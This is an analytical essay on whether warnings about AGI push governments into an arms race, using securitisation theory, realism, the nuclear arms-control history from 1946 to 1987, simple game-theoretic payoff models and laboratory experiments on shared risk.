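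The thing to be protected is usually the nation. Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver, two of the theory's founders, used the word *macrosecuritisation* for attempts to protect something larger, such as humanity. Nathan Sears's dissertation, summarised in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, is about why these attempts keep failing. In his account, AGI can be presented as a threat to everybody, so that the great powers must restrain themselves together, or a rival with AGI can be presented as a threat to the nation, so that the nation must get it first. No world government exists to act on the first view, so its success depends on the great powers agreeing on it.

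Sears names three conditions that decide which story prevails: whether the distribution of power among states is stable, how strong the domestic groups promoting each story are and what they stand to gain, and what leaders believe about threats. A prime minister will probably adopt the national story if they regard China as an enemy, govern while China is catching up, and hear most often from companies and generals who would gain from a race.

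If Sears is right, a warning can lead governments to race each other even if they don't react as frightened people do. The householder who puts the leaflet in a drawer is trying to stop thinking about the river, whereas a government that races out of fear of its rival is acting on that fear, and may never have been very afraid of AGI itself. Only the last of Sears's conditions concerns psychology, and it includes beliefs that a leader could hold calmly.

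In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) doubt that humanity can replace the nation without other changes to the theory. The idea of security that Sears borrowed developed alongside national governments, enemies and emergency powers. In the 1990s, Wæver criticised scholars who wanted to treat poverty or the environment as security issues without considering how "us-and-them" thinking would affect the politics of those subjects. Hobson and Corry also distinguish a threat, which is direct and looming, from a risk, which concerns the conditions that make a future harm possible.

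If the criticism is right that the language of survival tends to bring national security habits with it, warning a government that AGI threatens humanity could encourage rivalry, even if the warning came with a complete treaty. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* similarly concluded that governments cooperate more easily when they manage AI as a risk. But Hobson and Corry argue from the history of the concept and do not show a warning having this effect. They are at least as worried that a few powerful states would claim emergency powers on humanity's behalf, which would be a different failure from a race.

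Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, write that the many attempts to treat nuclear weapons or climate change as a threat to all humanity have all failed, and that existing studies do not explain these failures convincingly. They criticize scholars for devising explanations case by case. Sears attempted a more general explanation, but his conditions are broad enough to fit almost any failure. Testing them would require examining a case in which rival great powers did agree.

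### The realist objection

Structural realists think much of this discussion of fear and language is irrelevant. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Kenneth Waltz argued that states rely on themselves for security because no higher authority protects them, not because of what their leaders feel. On this view, a government that learns a rival may soon have AGI has a reason to build its own, whatever its ministers feel. Warnings about AGI could therefore lead governments to build it even if governments do not react to threats as people do.

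Even if Waltz was right, a warning could still make a difference by informing a government of how powerful AGI would be. The lack of a remedy would then matter only if a remedy would have changed what the rival could do.

In *International Politics in the Age of Existential Threats*, Sears argued that weapons able to destroy humanity had made self-help obsolete, because when every state's survival depends on what the others do, none can secure itself through military force and the balance of power. This gives governments a good reason to stop relying on self-help, but realists can accept that reason and still predict that governments will continue to rely on it.

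Realism has more trouble explaining why states behave differently at different times. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on nuclear weapons in 1946 but succeeded in 1987, though they had no protector in either year. A realist can reply that the balance of power had changed, or that better inspections had made an agreement less dangerous. But inspections also make a remedy more believable, so psychologists expect them to help too. The two explanations differ only in details such as what leaders feared, what they thought possible, and whether they began to arm before or after they gave up on cooperation.

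### The scientists' warnings of 1945 and 1946

Some of the scientists who helped build the atomic bomb were among the first to warn governments about it. In June 1945 a committee of scientists in Chicago, led by the physicist James Franck, predicted in a report addressed to the US Secretary of War that a surprise atomic attack on Japan would start an arms race, and that the United States could not keep its lead for long. After Hiroshima, many scientists took their case to the public. In January 1946 the chemist Harold Urey published a magazine article called "I'm a Frightened Man", in which he told readers that he wanted to frighten them too.

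The scientists who gave these warnings also proposed a remedy, international control of atomic energy, and in March 1946 a US government committee explained how it might work. The Acheson-Lilienthal report, which the physicist Robert Oppenheimer did much to shape, began from the problem that a country can use the same uranium and many of the same plants for electricity or for bombs. Inspectors who visited national plants would therefore have to judge each government's intentions. The report proposed that an international authority own or manage the mines and the dangerous plants. Any country running its own uranium mine would then be breaking the rules, whatever it said the uranium was for. The authority would spread its plants among many countries, and a government that seized the ones on its territory would need perhaps a year to make bombs, which would give the others time to respond.

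President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American position at the United Nations. Baruch kept the international authority and added punishments that no great power could veto. Andrei Gromyko replied five days later with a Soviet proposal:

| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the dangerous plants? | An international authority | An international authority | Each country |
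| When does the United States give up its bombs? | At a late stage, on a timetable left to negotiation | Once controls and punishments are working | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| How do others detect cheating? | Any national mine or dangerous plant is a violation | The same, with inspections | To be settled later |
| What happens to cheats? | Other countries get early warning | Punishment, with no veto | The Security Council decides, with a veto |

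The two governments disagreed mainly about who should take a risk first. Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would open its territory and give up its own bomb project while the Americans still had bombs. Under the Soviet proposal, the Americans would destroy their bombs before anyone had worked out how to detect cheating. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but Soviet opposition kept the plan from going further. The United States had meanwhile tested two bombs in the Pacific. The Soviet Union exploded its first bomb in August 1949, and five months later Truman announced that the United States would develop the hydrogen bomb.

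Doubts about the Baruch Plan can't be why Stalin started racing. He put the Soviet bomb project on an emergency footing on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, when the scientists' public campaign had barely begun and ten months before Baruch spoke. The episode therefore fits the argument about AGI less well than it first appears to, even though scientists gave a frightening warning, neither government trusted the remedy on offer, and both raced.

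Neither Truman nor Stalin seems to have been frightened in the way the argument requires. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the European Journal of International Relations, describes Truman as only half persuaded that the bomb called for international control, and finds no sign that Stalin ever considered it. Stalin feared an American monopoly and believed a Soviet bomb would remedy it. Waltz and Sears both explain this better than Janis and Mann do. Stalin would probably have rejected the original Acheson-Lilienthal report as well, since it too would have let outsiders run mines and plants on Soviet soil.

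Americans also heard the national story before the scientists' warnings. Truman first announced the bomb sixteen hours after it was dropped on Hiroshima. The historian James J. Farrell argues that the people who built it had spent six years creating the terms in which Americans, and Truman himself, first understood it. These included assumptions about war, weapons and secrecy. By the time scientists could speak freely about a danger to civilisation, most of their audience already knew the bomb as the weapon that had beaten Japan.

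The best case for the argument comes from American opinion. In *By the Bomb's Early Light* (1985), the historian Paul Boyer suggested that the scientists' campaign of fear had helped prepare Americans to accept nuclear superiority as the answer, which is close to saying that the warnings contributed to the arms race. However, the campaign's effect is hard to separate from the effects of Soviet conduct in eastern Europe and the discovery of Soviet atomic spies. In 1945, before the campaign was well under way, most Americans were also already telling pollsters that their country should keep the bomb's secrets to itself.

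### A partial remedy

Between the failure of 1946 and the treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a smaller measure, limits on nuclear testing. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) reports that American hydrogen bomb tests in 1954 spread radioactive ash over seven thousand square miles of the Pacific and sickened Japanese fishermen 85 miles away. In 1959 radioactive strontium turned up in American wheat and milk. Campaigners demanded an end to the tests, which was a simpler remedy than putting the world's uranium under one authority. By late 1959, 77% of Americans wanted to extend the temporary halt to testing then in force.

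Boyer notes that opposition to nuclear testing weakened when relations with Moscow were tense and grew when they improved. If fear of nuclear war had driven people towards cooperation, opposition should have grown during the tense periods. The pattern fits Sears's idea that fear of a rival can crowd out fear of a common danger.

American officials also worried about frightening people. At a cabinet meeting in December 1959 they discussed *On the Beach*, a film in which Australians wait for fallout from a nuclear war to kill them. The director of civil defence complained that it left viewers with "a feeling of utter hopelessness" and so discouraged them from preparing. An official analysis, by contrast, warned that the film might make audiences want to ban nuclear weapons altogether. The government preferred measures that families could take at home. In 1961 President Kennedy urged Americans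 to build shelters, and his administration distributed 35 million copies of a booklet on civil defence.

The treaty of 1963 banned all nuclear tests except those underground, and the public was euphoric. Then most people lost interest. In 1959, 64% of Americans had named war as the country's most urgent problem, but by 1965 only 16% did. The Student Peace Union, which had drawn hundreds of delegates to its conventions, disbanded after only 25 delegates came in 1964. Boyer considered whether people had relaxed because the danger had shrunk, and pointed out that both governments kept developing and deploying nuclear weapons rapidly, testing them underground.

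So a believable remedy can calm people without removing much of the danger. A treaty that capped the size of training runs but ignored other ways of improving AI might similarly calm a worried public and the ministers who answer to it.

### The 1980s

Fear of nuclear war returned around 1980. The Soviet Union had aimed new medium-range missiles at western Europe, NATO was preparing to station American ones there, and the United States was enlarging its arsenal. In June 1982 as many as a million people gathered in New York to protest against the arms race. President Ronald Reagan responded to the nuclear danger in two different ways. In March 1983 he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on shooting down missiles in flight. In December 1987 he and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which abolished a class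 of missiles.

The Strategic Defense Initiative looks like a turn to self-help. Reagan disliked having to choose between retaliating against a Soviet attack and submitting to it, and talks on missiles in Europe were making no progress. He put his hopes in a shield that needed no Soviet consent. Many physicists thought it could not work. Janis and Mann might have called his confidence in it bolstering, meaning that he exaggerated the merits of his chosen option and played down its flaws.

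Others around Reagan had more ordinary motives. His military chiefs were interested in defences partly because Congress kept rejecting plans for where to put a new land-based missile. SDI also gave the president an answer to the campaign for a nuclear freeze. The freeze was a popular, cooperative remedy, but Reagan rejected it because he thought it would preserve a Soviet lead. Soviet leaders saw the shield as a threat, since a country that could block retaliation might be more willing to strike first.

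That autumn Reagan watched *The Day After* before its broadcast. The film hardly changed public opinion on arms policy, but Reagan wrote in his diary that it had left him greatly depressed. He also wrote that the United States had to keep a deterrent and make sure there was never a nuclear war. In November a NATO exercise called Able Archer alarmed some Soviet officials, who feared it might be cover for a real attack. Historians disagree about how serious the alarm was. Reagan wrote soon afterwards that Soviet leaders seemed so afraid of being attacked that somebody should reassure them, and in January 1984 he gave a more conciliatory speech.

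When Reagan wrote this, the missile talks were stalled and no treaty was within reach. Soviet negotiators walked out a few days later. If frightened leaders who see no remedy become defensive, Reagan should have avoided the subject or grown more hostile. Instead he looked for a way to resume talks while continuing with SDI. One reason may be that he had come to see the Soviet leaders as frightened too. A rival who fears war is easier to bargain with than one who is planning it, so learning of their fear could have strengthened his belief in cooperation even without a proposed plan.

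The believable remedy came later, and the two governments had to build it. When Gorbachev took power in 1985, the Soviet economy was weak and he badly wanted to cut military spending. At a summit in Iceland in October 1986, he and Reagan discussed abolishing nuclear weapons, but they failed to agree because Gorbachev wanted strict limits on SDI. Early in 1987 he dropped those limits as a condition for a treaty on medium-range missiles. He also accepted inspections on Soviet soil, which his predecessors had resisted for decades. Under the treaty, the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each stationed inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile plants.

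Realists can explain part of this. The Soviet Union was falling behind, and the American missiles that reached Europe in late 1983 gave it something to bargain for. But the leaders before Gorbachev faced much the same balance of power and refused similar terms, so his own beliefs probably mattered a great deal, as Sears's theory allows. The treaty was easier to verify than one on AGI would be. Its inspectors looked for missiles, which are large and which both armies already knew how to count, whereas a government could train a dangerous AI in a building that looks like any other data centre.

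The two governments also kept tens of thousands of warheads that the treaty did not cover. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* gives an explanation for why states have kept nuclear weapons for so long that does not depend on panic or denial. When the bomb was new, people disagreed about whether it threatened humanity. By the time most of them recognised the danger, governments had built their defences around the bomb and would have found it hard to give up. Many people also believe that nuclear weapons make major wars rarer. A war would be much worse if deterrence ever failed, but that may be unlikely in any one year, and much of the harm would fall on other countries and later generations.

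Each government therefore has a reason to keep the weapons and leave the problem to its successors. The public does not press governments very hard to solve it. Surveys have found that many Americans and Russians think a nuclear war could well kill them, yet most do not list it among their country's biggest problems. Some feel they can do nothing about it, as Witte would expect, but others think of it as a problem for the distant future. The article suggests that governments might respond to AI in the same way. If each more capable system brings large benefits and only a small added chance of catastrophe, a government could understand and believe the warning and still put off stopping each year.

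## Whether racing is a defensive reaction or a reasoned choice

A government may also respond to a warning by speeding up AGI development. Suppose the prime minister listens to her adviser's warning and then doubles the budget of the national AGI project. The argument's fourth premise treats this as a defensive reaction, but she could have made the same decision for any of three reasons.

She may be in denial. If she denied everything the adviser told her, she would have no reason to build AGI, so her denial has to be selective. She believes that AGI would be powerful but refuses to believe that it could escape control.

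She may want to feel in control. Racing gives her contracts to sign and data centres to open. Whether or not this work makes anyone safer, she may find it easier to bear than waiting to see what a rival does. A householder might likewise spend the night piling sandbags at the front door while water comes up through the floor.

Or she may have judged that racing is her best remedy. She accepts that AGI could escape control, doubts that rivals will stop, and would rather her own engineers built it than theirs.

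Denial and the wish to feel in control are both forms of fear control, whereas racing as a remedy is an attempt at danger control, even if mistaken. If most warned governments race to reduce the danger, warnings might still encourage racing, but the research on fear appeals would not explain why.

A defensive decision to race and a reasoned one look alike from outside. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two perfectly rational states and concludes that each would race, preferring some chance of controlling the outcome to "the certainty of helplessness", but the same words could describe panic. A leader can also have both motives, if she decides to race on reasoned grounds and then, as Janis and Mann would expect, talks herself out of worrying about it.

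### What evidence would tell the motives apart

Offering the prime minister a treaty that would work might not reveal why she is racing, because she might stop whatever her motive was. Witte's model predicts that frightened people will address a danger once they believe in a remedy, and a leader who races only because she has no better option would accept one. A refusal would also be ambiguous, since she may doubt that the rival would comply.

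Her private beliefs and her reactions to news would reveal more:

| Evidence | Denial | Wish to feel in control | Racing as a remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her private estimate of the danger | Falls after the warning, and rises once she sees a remedy | Stays high | Changes only with evidence about AGI |
| Reports that the project is making the country less safe | She disputes them | She avoids them | She asks for them and may change course |
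| Spending on safety | Little | Whatever is visible | As much as her lead allows |
| News that the rival has stopped | She carries on | She carries on | She slows down |

A leader who has studied the evidence and calmly concluded that engineers can control AGI would spend little on safety, just as a leader in denial would. Unlike the leader in denial, she would not change her estimate of the danger if shown a remedy.

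Public statements are poor evidence of why a leader races, because even one who races to reduce the danger has reasons to play it down, such as reassuring voters. Cabinet papers and requests to the intelligence services would be better evidence, but governments tend to keep these secret for decades.

A state's reaction to news about its rival can also mislead. In late 1944 American intelligence officers learned that Germany was nowhere near an atomic bomb, but the Manhattan Project continued. Fear of a German bomb had helped to start it, but by then American leaders also wanted the bomb for the war against Japan. A state that keeps racing after its rival stops may want the technology for its own sake rather than be trying to control fear.

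### Cooperation as a form of self-help

A government that relies on itself does not have to race. The political scientist Charles Glaser made this point about arms control in the mid-1990s, in an article called *Realists as Optimists*. He accepted the realists' account of why states rely on themselves, but argued that competing is also risky. A state may lose the arms race, and even if it keeps up, the security dilemma makes its rival more dangerous. When those risks are larger than the risk that the rival will cheat on an agreement, a selfish state should prefer the agreement as a form of self-help.

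The fourth premise treats self-reliance and racing as one step. If Glaser is right, they are separate steps, and whether self-reliance leads to racing depends on how the government compares the dangers.

### A worked example

Suppose State A and a rival could each build AGI. For A, mutual restraint is worth 0, winning the race 50, losing it −50, and a catastrophe −100.

If A races, the rival races too, and each has an even chance of finishing first. Whoever finishes first causes a catastrophe with probability *d*. If there is no catastrophe, A is as likely to gain 50 as to lose 50, so these cancel out. Racing is therefore worth −100*d* on average.

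If A restrains itself, the rival does the same with probability *q*, in which case the result is 0. Otherwise the rival builds AGI alone, and A either loses the race (−50) or suffers the catastrophe along with everyone else (−100), for an expected value of −50(1 + *d*). The expected value of restraint is therefore −50(1 − *q*)(1 + *d*).

Comparing the two values shows that A should restrain itself when

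*q* > (1 − *d*) / (1 + *d*).

*q* measures how far A trusts the rival, and the right-hand side is the minimum trust A needs. If A puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1, it needs to be at least 82% sure that the rival will hold back. If a warning raises its estimate to 0.5, being 33% sure is enough.

A state with a *q* of only 0.2 would still race after this warning, but would gain less by doing so. Before the warning, racing was worth −10 and restraint −44, so racing had an advantage of 34. After the warning, the values are −50 and −60, which reduces the advantage to 10. The advantage would disappear if the estimated risk rose above two-thirds.

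In general, racing's advantage is 50(1 − *q*)(1 − *d*) − 100*qd*. The first term is what A expects to lose by letting the rival win, and the second is the catastrophe it expects to avert if both hold back. A higher *d* shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. So a warning that AGI is dangerous whoever builds it always makes racing less attractive, provided A's trust and its view of the prize stay the same.

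This counts against the claim that such a warning is worse than silence, at least for states that reason like A. It also gives a way to distinguish reasoned racing from fear control. Suppose trust stays low while the warnings become more alarming. Under Witte's model, defensive reactions should get stronger, because threat exceeds efficacy by a wider margin. But a state that reasons like A should become less inclined to race.

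The example also supports including a remedy in a warning, though the remedy changes A's decision only if A takes the danger seriously. Suppose a proposed treaty raises A's trust from 0.2 to 0.4. If A puts the risk at 0.5, it now restrains itself, because restraint is worth −45 and racing −50. If A has heard no warning and still puts the risk at 0.1, it races anyway, because racing is worth −10 and restraint −33.

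A warning can still do harm by changing A's other beliefs. If A's trust in its rival is 0.9 and it puts the risk at 0.1, it restrains itself. If the warning comes with so much talk of cheating that A's trust falls to 0.2, A races even if it now puts the risk at 0.5.

The warning might also persuade A that AGI is a bigger prize than it had thought, as Landau-Taylor fears. Suppose A had valued winning at 10 and losing at −10. With a *q* of 0.2 and a *d* of 0.1, racing had an advantage of about 5. If the warning raises the stakes to 50 and the risk to 0.5, the advantage rises to 10.

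### Whose AGI the warning calls dangerous

So far both builders have been equally likely to cause a catastrophe. A warning could instead convince A that only the rival's AGI is dangerous, or only its own. With *q* at 0.2, the results are:

| What A believes | Risk if A builds it | Risk if the rival builds it | Value of racing | Value of restraint | Racing's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 0.1 | 0.1 | −10 | −44 | 34 |
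| Anyone's AGI is dangerous | 0.5 | 0.5 | −50 | −60 | 10 |
| The rival's AGI is dangerous | 0.1 | 0.5 | −20 | −60 | 40 |
| A's own AGI is dangerous | 0.5 | 0.1 | −40 | −44 | 4 |

The warning about the rival's AGI is the only one that strengthens the case for racing. It gives A a reason to finish first besides winning, which is to keep a careless builder from getting there. Tan calls this reason the "saviour premium". It equals the harm from ruin multiplied by the difference between the two sides' chances of keeping AGI under control. A state that trusts its own engineers more than its rival's will therefore hurry more the worse it thinks the catastrophe would be.

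An adviser could therefore make the prime minister more eager to race without frightening her into a defensive reaction. If he tells her that China's laboratories are reckless and doesn't mention her own country's, racing becomes more reasonable given what she believes. Racing becomes less reasonable if he tells her that nobody knows how to control AGI, including the national champions she is about to fund.

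In this example, however, a warning about the rival's AGI makes racing more attractive only if A thinks the rival is more likely to carry on than to stop. The warning makes a more trusting state less inclined to race, because racing would bring a dangerous builder into a contest it might otherwise have stayed out of.

*The Manhattan Trap* describes a case in which the choice to race also depends on whose system is dangerous. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States does not, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control. A US government that cares only about national survival will go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%. It would wait if a warning persuaded it that the risk of losing control of its own system was above 20%.

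### What the example leaves out

All the values are invented, and the one for catastrophe matters most. At −100, human extinction is only twice as bad as losing to a rival. If the value were −1,000, the trust needed at a risk of 0.1 would fall from 0.82 to 0.31. A government's decision may therefore depend more on how bad it thinks a catastrophe would be, compared with defeat, than on how likely it thinks one is.

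The example also assumes that the rival notices A racing and joins in. If A could race in secret while the rival held back, A would win without a contest. Racing in secret would be worth 35 at a risk of 0.1 and −25 at a risk of 0.5. A would therefore be tempted to cheat at any risk below one-third, and the rival, knowing this, would have less reason to hold back.

Real governments also have more choices than racing or stopping, and they can change their minds. They influence how much their rivals trust them, and they are made up of people who disagree. Several published models drop at least one of the example's assumptions.

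### Whether a bigger danger restrains a race

In Tan's model, the first state to deploy AGI takes nearly everything if it works. If it doesn't, both states suffer equally, whichever deployed first, so the size of the catastrophe has no effect on when they deploy. Tan calls the conditions in which states deploy despite expecting a loss the "suicide region", and shows that this region grows as the potential catastrophe gets worse. He also expects that a smaller AI disaster would fail to slow the race, because the winner would still take nearly everything.

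The worked example gives the same result when *q* is 0. Racing's advantage is then 50(1 − *d*), and the −100 for catastrophe drops out. Tan gets this result by assuming that the race is under way and that the rival will deploy even if a state waits. Tan contrasts this with a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who model the choice before a race begins and find that mutual restraint can be stable once the harm from losing control exceeds the advantage of being first. If the rival might stop, the size of the catastrophe matters again.

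In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that respond to each other, choosing at every moment how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady pace. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms race when this risk is low, but when it is high, racing is no longer stable and the leader pauses to let safety research catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or pausing can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

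In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint is possible because a firm that pauses can start again if its rival catches up, so pausing does not mean losing the race. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest systems for a while, because a firm that cheats can then build a longer lead before anyone reacts. The model covers companies that care only about profit, but Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

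Roussel and colleagues model states directly, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if the winner has raced. Suppose two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and both are fairly sure that superintelligence can be built. Their formulas then imply that both states race if catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If it is more than about 8.9 times as bad, each pauses whatever the other does. Between these thresholds, each does what it expects the other to do.

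The argument about AGI applies best to that middle range, which Roussel and colleagues call the world of "Trust". A warning might move two governments into this range from the one where racing was their only stable choice. They could still race if they had no reason to trust each other, but the warning would have made an agreement possible.

The range depends on the assumptions. If the states are less sure that anyone can build superintelligence, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. If one state is well ahead, it may pause while the laggard races, seeing a chance to overtake. The same warning can then lead one government to hold back without changing what the other does, even if both believe it.

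### Whether self-interest favours restraint

*The Manhattan Trap* and two later papers argue that selfish states should prefer not to race. Katzke and Futerman start from the usual case for racing, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. They reply that a rival who believes this has a reason to attack the project before it succeeds. Even if a state avoided war and kept control of the system, whoever ran the system would gain enormous power at home, which they think could end American democracy.

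They conclude that the two states face a trust dilemma, as in the "Trust" world of Roussel and colleagues. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. In the worked example, the threshold was 82% at a risk of 0.1. The thresholds differ almost entirely because the two examples assume different values for how much better peace is than racing, and neither value was measured.

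Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question how much a state would gain by winning the race. A state slightly ahead in AI may not be able to dominate one slightly behind, and the state behind could steal its rival's model or sabotage its data centres. In the worked example, if winning is worth 20 instead of 50 and losing is worth −20, the trust needed at a risk of 0.1 falls from 0.82 to 0.64.

They present their case as a series of payoff tables. In the first, which represents the usual argument for racing, each state does better by racing whatever the other does. They then lower the value of a mutual race because of its dangers, and the value of racing alone because victory may not bring dominance. After these changes, a state whose rival holds back gets 3 points whether it races or not, but a state whose rival races gets 1 point by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore still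 the safer choice for a state with any doubt that its rival will hold back.

So Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case against racing depends on a state being able to influence its rival. A state that races may convince its rival to race too, and it has other ways to discourage the rival, such as deterrence and agreements. They take no position on what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race no matter what, because they think no state is in that position. A prime minister who believes her state is in that position could accept most of their paper and still race.

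A country with a lead may be able to pause for a while without having to trust anyone. In a simulation described in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), when two countries race at full speed, a global catastrophe follows 80% of the time. If both pause for 12 months to do safety research, the risk falls to 27%, compared with 29% if only the leader does. The leader cannot pause alone for longer without being overtaken, but a joint pause can last 24 months, which lowers the risk to 7%.

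However, these figures assume that the danger ends once the first country's AI gets through its dangerous period safely. If the second country's AI must still go through its own, the risk after a 24-month joint pause is 79%. The simulation also measures risk to the world, and a government may give up a large reduction in that risk to keep its lead.

### Warnings as news about a rival

A warning about AGI can reveal who is ahead in building it as well as how dangerous it is. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious weaknesses in widely used software, and the head of OpenAI called the presentation "fear-based marketing". *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models how such warnings can speed up competitors.

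In Ding's model, a laboratory finds proof of a dangerous capability and decides whether to publish it. If it does, others can protect themselves, for example by repairing their software. But advanced laboratories make such discoveries more often, so a rival that reads the warning also learns that the sender may be ahead. The confirmed danger makes hurrying riskier for the rival, while the sender's probable lead makes catching up more valuable. If the lead seems likely enough, the rival speeds up at least some of the time, even though it fully believes the warning.

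A true warning can therefore cause racing without any fear control. The laboratory may still have been right to publish it. If a laboratory's only reward for publishing is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too, it will publish only when the protection outweighs the rival's extra speed. Ding shows that, in that case, voluntary warnings reduce the expected risk overall. This may not hold if someone pays laboratories to report dangers.

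Ding models laboratories, but a prime minister could draw the same conclusion from a foreign counterpart's warning. She would learn much less about who is ahead from her own adviser's warning, because the adviser has no AGI project.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) finds that states compete less when they learn that they are far apart, and cut corners on safety when they learn that they are close. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a state that is behind but still capable is willing to gamble on unsafe technology if it regards the leader as a bitter enemy. It waits if it is less hostile or too far behind to win.

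An online experiment gives some support to this worry about laggards. Participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) played companies racing in pairs to develop a technology, and chose safe or unsafe development in each round. They could see their opponent's last choice and both companies' progress. Being behind made people choose unsafe development. However, a reckless player endangered only their own company, so the experiment cannot show whether fear of a shared catastrophe would have restrained players.

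Governments may also have good reason to disbelieve a rival's warning. According to *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a laboratory that shares alarming evidence can seem to be exaggerating to slow its competitors down. The warning is most credible to rivals who are nearly able to check the evidence themselves. In a race, such suspicion may be a sensible guess about the sender's motives, though Witte would class it as reactance.

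### Games about a shared loss

Formal models assume that players reason well. Laboratory games show what people do when a group must act together to avoid a loss, although the stakes are small.

In 2008 Manfred Milinski and colleagues published an experiment in which students played in groups of six. Each student had 40 euros and, in each of ten rounds, could pay 0, 2 or 4 euros into a common fund. If the fund reached 120 euros, they kept the money they had left. If it fell short, they all lost their remaining money with a probability announced at the start. When that probability was 90%, five of the ten groups reached the target. At 50%, one of ten did, and at 10%, none did.

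People therefore cooperated more when the danger was greater, as the worked example predicts. At a 10% risk, paying made little sense, because a student's fair share of the fund was 20 euros and the expected loss from keeping all 40 was only 4. But half the groups failed even at 90%, when nearly everyone stood to gain from success, so belief in the danger was not enough to make them coordinate.

Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg found in 2012 that when players knew exactly how much the group had to contribute to avoid a catastrophe, they nearly always contributed enough, even if they did not know how bad the catastrophe would be. When they knew only a range for the required amount, cooperation collapsed. Each player could keep the money, either hoping that the group had already done enough or fearing that it would fall short anyway. In a later experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg found that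 narrowing the range restored cooperation only once little uncertainty was left.

Most warnings about AGI describe the catastrophe vividly, but nobody can say at what level of capability AI becomes uncontrollable, so a government may hope that one more advance is safe. If these games are a guide, evidence about where that level lies would do more to encourage cooperation than a more frightening description of the catastrophe.

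But the games leave out the temptation that matters most in a race, which is to gain power over the others. A player who contributes nothing only saves a few euros, and nobody can escape the loss by acting alone. An experiment closer to the prime minister's choice would let each player secretly take a gamble that could win them a large prize but put everyone at risk. The researchers would vary how dangerous the gamble was and how much the players trusted one another, and privately ask those who gambled why they did.

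## What governments have done since the AI warnings began

Governments have heard public warnings about AGI for more than three years. If the warnings make them race, there should be some sign of it, such as the military funding that Ben Landau-Taylor, who studies industrial economics, predicted in January 2025. He wrote that if campaigners convinced Washington that AI was "the key to the future of all humanity" and too dangerous for private companies, the government would pay for military research, as it had with every powerful new technology for a century, rather than regulate AI to a halt. He added that it would probably hire the same researchers.

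### Landau-Taylor's argument

Landau-Taylor bases this prediction on the history of the AI companies. For years, campaigners argued that superintelligence was achievable and would be supremely powerful, and some of the people they convinced decided to build it. Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, had funded an institute that warned about superintelligence, and he met DeepMind's founder at one of the institute's events. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety and helped found OpenAI months later. A foundation that funded much of the campaigning directed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. In 2021 several OpenAI employees left to start Anthropic, citing AI safety as their reason.

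In 2013 Landau-Taylor asked two of the movement's leaders why publicity about the danger wouldn't inspire people to speed up the research. By his account, both agreed that it might, and neither argued that the benefits would outweigh that risk.

Landau-Taylor's argument doesn't require anyone to be frightened. In his account, the audience hears that AI could be both extremely powerful and extremely dangerous, and pursues the power. He also complains that the campaigners have no agreed policy, since some want export controls to keep the West ahead of China and others want a treaty with China. He concludes that people who lack a specific proposal that is likely to work should try to improve public institutions instead of trying to slow AI down. This resembles the advice that a warning needs a remedy, though he doesn't draw on psychology to reach it.

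OpenAI's early history is a better example than the ones he gives. In February 2015 Sam Altman, later the company's chief executive, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In May he emailed Musk that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". OpenAI launched that December.

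Altman believed in the danger, saw no way to prevent it, and built the technology himself. The argument about AGI predicts that governments will follow the same pattern. But his email reads as if he had weighed his options, and he also had a lot to gain from founding an AI company.

### Replies to Landau-Taylor

The most serious reply is that commercial success would have drawn governments in anyway. ChatGPT reached about 100 million users within two months of its release in November 2022, and after that governments could see that AI mattered without philosophers' warnings. Landau-Taylor partly concedes this, saying that in 2013 he and others had imagined a race against credible foreign projects, whereas the race that followed was between American companies competing for profit.

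However, ChatGPT came from a company whose founders had heard the warnings, so the reply leaves open how much later such a product would have arrived without OpenAI. Perhaps the delay would have been short, since Google researchers published the design behind today's chatbots in 2017. Landau-Taylor's list of donations and meetings shows that the founders knew the campaigners, but not what they would have done if they hadn't.

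His claim about the past hundred years is also too strong. In 1974 biologists who had learned to splice DNA warned that the technique might be dangerous and called for a halt to some experiments. Two years later the US National Institutes of Health issued safety rules, and American research went mainly into medicine. The Soviet Union secretly used genetic engineering to develop weapons, so the example is only partly reassuring. But it shows that the US government can respond to a warning about a powerful technology without turning it over to the military, at least when the people giving the warning can say what precautions to take.

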